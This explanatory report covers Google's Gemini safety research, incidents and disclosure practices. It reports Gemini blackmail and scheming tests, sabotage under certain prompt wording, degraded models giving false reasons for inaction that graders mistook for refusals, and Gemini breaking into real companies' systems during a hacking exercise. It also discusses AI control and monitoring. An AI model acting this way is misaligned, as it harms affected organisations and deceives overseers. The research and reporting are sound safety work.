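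Replacing a bad response in the training data with a good one can work where deleting it does not. After a deletion, the model still learns from similar behaviour elsewhere in the data, whereas a replacement gives it an example of what to do instead. The good responses must come from a teacher model that already behaves well, and the researchers suggest RL as one way to get one. RL could therefore matter to Gemini's safety even if it adds little to a given model directly, because later models could learn from the responses of a model trained with it.

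The researchers call the results preliminary, and they don't know exactly which examples carry the traits. They worked mostly with Olmo's prompts, so the findings may not transfer fully to Gemini's own training data. Olmo is also a less capable model, and probably avoided blackmail because it rarely noticed the opportunity. But that cannot fully explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. The version trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, but was the least likely to act on it.

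Date confusion may not be unique to Gemini either. One reader of the Google DeepMind post ran some quick tests on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found that the Gemma models showed little more doubt about the date than a model from the Chinese Qwen family.

### Adding good traits

The third study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried the opposite approach. The researchers wrote a short list of traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have and taught it those traits in two ways. In "midtraining", which comes between pretraining and SFT, they trained the model on invented blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers that described Gemini as having the traits. In SFT, they trained it on conversations in which the assistant displayed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these conversations with the relevant trait in its instructions, and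 the researchers removed those instructions before training.

The SFT data consisted of single exchanges in which a user wanted difficult advice. The researchers deliberately chose tests that looked different, to see whether the traits would carry over:

- In a long therapy role-play, another model posed as a client with delusions and tried to get Gemini to confirm them.
- Gemini had to use tools under strong pressure to break a rule.
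- In a simulated workplace, Gemini faced a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy, and could respond with harmful acts such as leaking information.
- An auditing model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and changed its approach as the conversation went on.

The SFT improved results on all of these tests, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of SFT. The model's general abilities stayed about the same. Encouragingly, training on advice also improved behaviour in tasks that involved actions.

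Training examples could easily teach Gemini the wrong lesson, even when each one looked reasonable. In an early attempt to make Gemini ask for clarification when a request was vague, the researchers included so many examples of this that the model began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool that searches a dataset for overused patterns before training begins.

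The researchers suspected that Gemini might be learning to confirm delusions from examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, and they used the tool to test this. Removing those examples cut the share of Gemini's replies that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but made little difference to how often it confirmed delusions. The models trained on the invented conversations did much better than the original on this test, with or without those examples.

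Midtraining was much harder to get right than SFT. The researchers went many weeks without a positive result, and the model often lost basic abilities. Some of these losses could look like good behaviour. For example, a model that can no longer use its tools can't misuse them, and it may give a false reason for not acting that a grader mistakes for a principled refusal. Early midtrained models could also list the desired traits when asked about their values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

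That gap is relevant to an objection from a reader of the Google DeepMind post, who worried that such training might only teach a model to tell pleasant stories about itself while it does something else. The tests with tools partly address this worry because they measured Gemini's actions. But they were simulations, and the models tested had not gone through Gemini's later RL. The first of the June studies gives some reason to expect the traits to survive that RL, but the researchers did not report testing this here. They also used the auditing model to refine their method, so the improvement on that test is weaker evidence than the improvement on the other three.

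### Behaviour outside Google's own tests

In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that this happened during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but a real company had the same name, and Gemini had internet access by mistake.

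Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies, according to Sabin. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems on its side.

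The main fault was in the test. Gemini had been assigned to break into a system, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether it would help a criminal who asked, but better evidence about whether it notices the limits of a task. According to Sabin, it did notice, but only after it had broken in. Ideally, a well-trained agent would check whether a target was real before entering. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in similar incidents during Irregular's tests, so this weakness was not unique to Gemini.

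The delay before the public learned of the break-ins also drew criticism. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July. If Google first found out then, it kept quiet for about seven weeks before the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested models from six companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash, in simulations where they acted as agents. Its researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions, so the results can show what a model is capable of, but they are a poor guide to how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

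The wording of a test can also change the result. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Google's own tests for covert misbehaviour. One reader pointed out that Gemini sabotaged its task less often when phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" were removed from the prompt. In these tests, Gemini 3.1 also produced more reasoning related to scheming than 3.0 or 2.5. The reader asked whether the newer model was less well aligned or just better at spotting opportunities to scheme. Further training might fix poor alignment, but the ability to spot opportunities could grow with each more capable model.

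## What does Google disclose about Gemini's safety, and what do critics say?

Most of what outsiders know about Gemini's safety comes from documents that Google writes about its own models, so their knowledge depends on when Google publishes these documents and how much they contain. In 2025, critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments in how it handled the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

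### Three kinds of document

Google's model cards summarize a model's safety, and its technical reports give more detail. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that Google may update a card after publishing it. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that Google will publish only one technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. People can therefore use a preview model for months before the report on it appears.

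Google's Frontier Safety Framework reports cover only severe risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and exploratory work on misalignment. For each area, Google defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

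Google's work on cyberattacks shows how it sets and tests such a level. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and, with one or two experts for each, estimated what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro hard hacking challenges to estimate how much cheaper the model could make a serious attack. Its work in other areas is less developed. Google calls its estimates of CBRN harm highly uncertain and does not try to quantify the risks from automated AI research. It has not set an explicit limit on acceptable risk for its tests of stealth and situational awareness.

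It is unclear how much of these documents Gemini Safety writes. The reports probably draw on the team's evaluations and work on the company's FSF commitments. Dragan co-signed the post on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, but that does not show who drafted the longer report on the model.

### What Google had promised

Google made three relevant sets of voluntary promises before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to the terms quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report should include "the safety evaluations conducted", though a company need only disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities to the extent it responsibly can. Each report should also discuss significant limitations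 and societal risks such as bias, and give "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that asks companies to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these, companies should:

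- "assess the risks posed by their frontier models" before deploying them, and consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate";
- "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, unless this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society;
- "explain how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, whether they are governments, academics, civil society groups or members of the public.

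None of these passages sets a deadline for publication.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. It said the model beat its rivals on benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming".

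The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to TechCrunch. Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests but considered the release experimental, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. Such releases were meant to make a model available in a limited way so that Google could collect feedback and improve it. But as TIME pointed out, Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

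Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card accompanied a "preview" version, which PauseAI considers essentially the same model in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Its safety section was brief. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives the card's length as six pages, while TIME gives it as eight.

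On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations. In it, Google reported "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not to a dangerous level, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI says that Google's technical reports from April to June neither named the testers nor indicated whether governments had taken part.

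On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter signed by 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

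A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told TIME that the outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but only after the public release.

### The complaints and Google's replies

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute criticized the delay, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and only the report was late. If so, the comparison is partly unfair, but outsiders could not check Google's claim without a report.

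Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected from the gaps in the April card that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He also considered the possibility that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model reached all users. Doshi's account of experimental releases is closer to this second explanation.

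Bankston also complained that the card was "meager", with no results from red-teaming tests such as attempts to get bioweapon instructions. Dataconomy reported similar concerns from two other critics. Peter Wildeford said that so little information, published so late, made it impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

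Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would come once per model family. The 28 April document partly addressed the complaint about detail by supplying some of the missing results. But Bankston worried that, by reporting once per family, Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

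The later FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro partly addresses that worry. In it, Google says it reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This should catch a version that has become much better at hacking, but might miss one that has only become more willing to help a hacker.

Google's defence is weak on the identity of the outside testers. In April 2025, it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. When the parliamentarians' letter came out, Google said it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". By then, it had named some of the testers to a magazine, five months after the release.

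TIME's finding about the UK institute is a separate problem, because tests that start after a release cannot inform the decision to release. Google said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google thus confirmed that the institute had access, but did not say when. But late access does not clearly breach the Seoul commitments, because companies agreed to external evaluations only "as appropriate".

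The critics' case is therefore strongest on the promise to explain the role of outside testers. PauseAI similarly says that Google "explicitly violated" this commitment but violated only the "spirit" of the one on assessing risks before deployment. It is harder to judge whether Google broke the White House promise, because that promise had no deadline and Google did eventually publish a report. The parliamentarians have asked for a set timeline, which would provide a deadline.

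Other companies also fell short. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". When the letter appeared, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, launched in July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

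Miller concluded that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for regulation. Bankston also wanted lawmakers to set enforceable transparency requirements. In Britain, Peter Kyle said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became technology minister, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation.

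### Shah's case against firm commitments

Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, doubts that pressing companies for firm commitments is a good idea. In the interview with Wiblin, he described such a commitment as a promise to take a particular action later without changing course, like "tying yourself to the mast". He thinks research moves too quickly for that. If Google had committed a few years ago to adding alignment research to its pretraining data, it would now have to do something that many researchers consider harmful. Shah would prefer more work on oversight by experts.

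Shah's doubts about evaluations before deployment are similarly practical. He thinks their benefits don't justify the effort. AI capabilities have tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, so he considers an unexpected leap from one model to the next unlikely. He makes an exception for the testing for present-day harms that Google does before every launch, because a model's tendency to misbehave is less predictable than its capabilities.

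Shah works for Google, whose commitments are in dispute, but his argument does not depend on that. It is much stronger against promises to use a particular safety method than against promises to publish, because Google could change its tests for every model and still report on release day whatever tests it had run. Critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly wanted this kind of disclosure.

His point about evaluations applies mainly to tests of dangerous capabilities. Even if progress is smooth, it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its CCL for CBRN threats, and needed further analysis to conclude that it had not.

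### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and dated the model's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report to the same month. The wait for results on dangerous capabilities was therefore shorter than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it was five weeks. The report's date doesn't include the day, so it doesn't show whether the report was ready at launch.

The report includes much more about outside testing than the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Independent groups chose their own methods, and Google considered their findings when deciding whether the model had reached a CCL. On chemical and biological threats, outside testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave less-trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear threats, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four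 levels. Google says these findings were consistent with its own.

But Google calls the groups only "third party evaluator(s)", so even their number is unclear. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter asked why Google had not named them, and argued that known testers could confirm the basic facts when a model comes out, even if their detailed reports took longer. Critics had made much the same complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

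Google does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether AI models could help novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario, compared with a control group that had only the internet. This trial is closer to real misuse than a written test, because laboratory work depends partly on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. However, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google describes the preliminary results without giving figures.

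The outside groups also tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one Google released. Google says the final version was not materially more capable, and the company ran some further CBRN tests as a precaution. That is reasonable evidence about what the model can do, but weaker evidence about how it tends to behave, which according to Shah can change more easily.

Google had also changed how it judged CBRN risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under the updated framework, which considers expected real-world harm more directly. The new method may well be better, but this result doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place despite this result.

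### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more gradually. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September 2026, when Google began giving access to selected partners, including the cyber defenders Kovacs described. Google held back wider access until it had done more safety and performance testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October, and Dragan and Popa published their post on the model's safety the same day.

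This is close to the process Doshi described in 2025, with a limited release first and safety documents at the full launch, but this time Google actually limited access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October 2026, so the first users probably had the model before the report came out. As with Gemini 3 Pro, the month alone does not show whether the report was ready on the day of the general release.

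The report is more than 90 pages long. It includes jailbreak tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, a kind of adversarial testing that Bankston had found missing from the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It also describes monitoring after launch and states the main assumptions behind Google's assessment of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Google concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that the overall process has not sped up significantly.

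One section covers AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, for example by monitoring its actions. Shah had told Wiblin that Google would probably rely on arguments based on control to show that Gemini was safe to use inside the company.

The report has separate subsections on independent testing for CBRN threats, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Its assessments of loss-of-control capabilities and risks include no such subsection, although the general sections on outside testing may cover them. Independent checks would be especially useful for loss of control, because the public cannot see how well Google monitors the models it uses internally.
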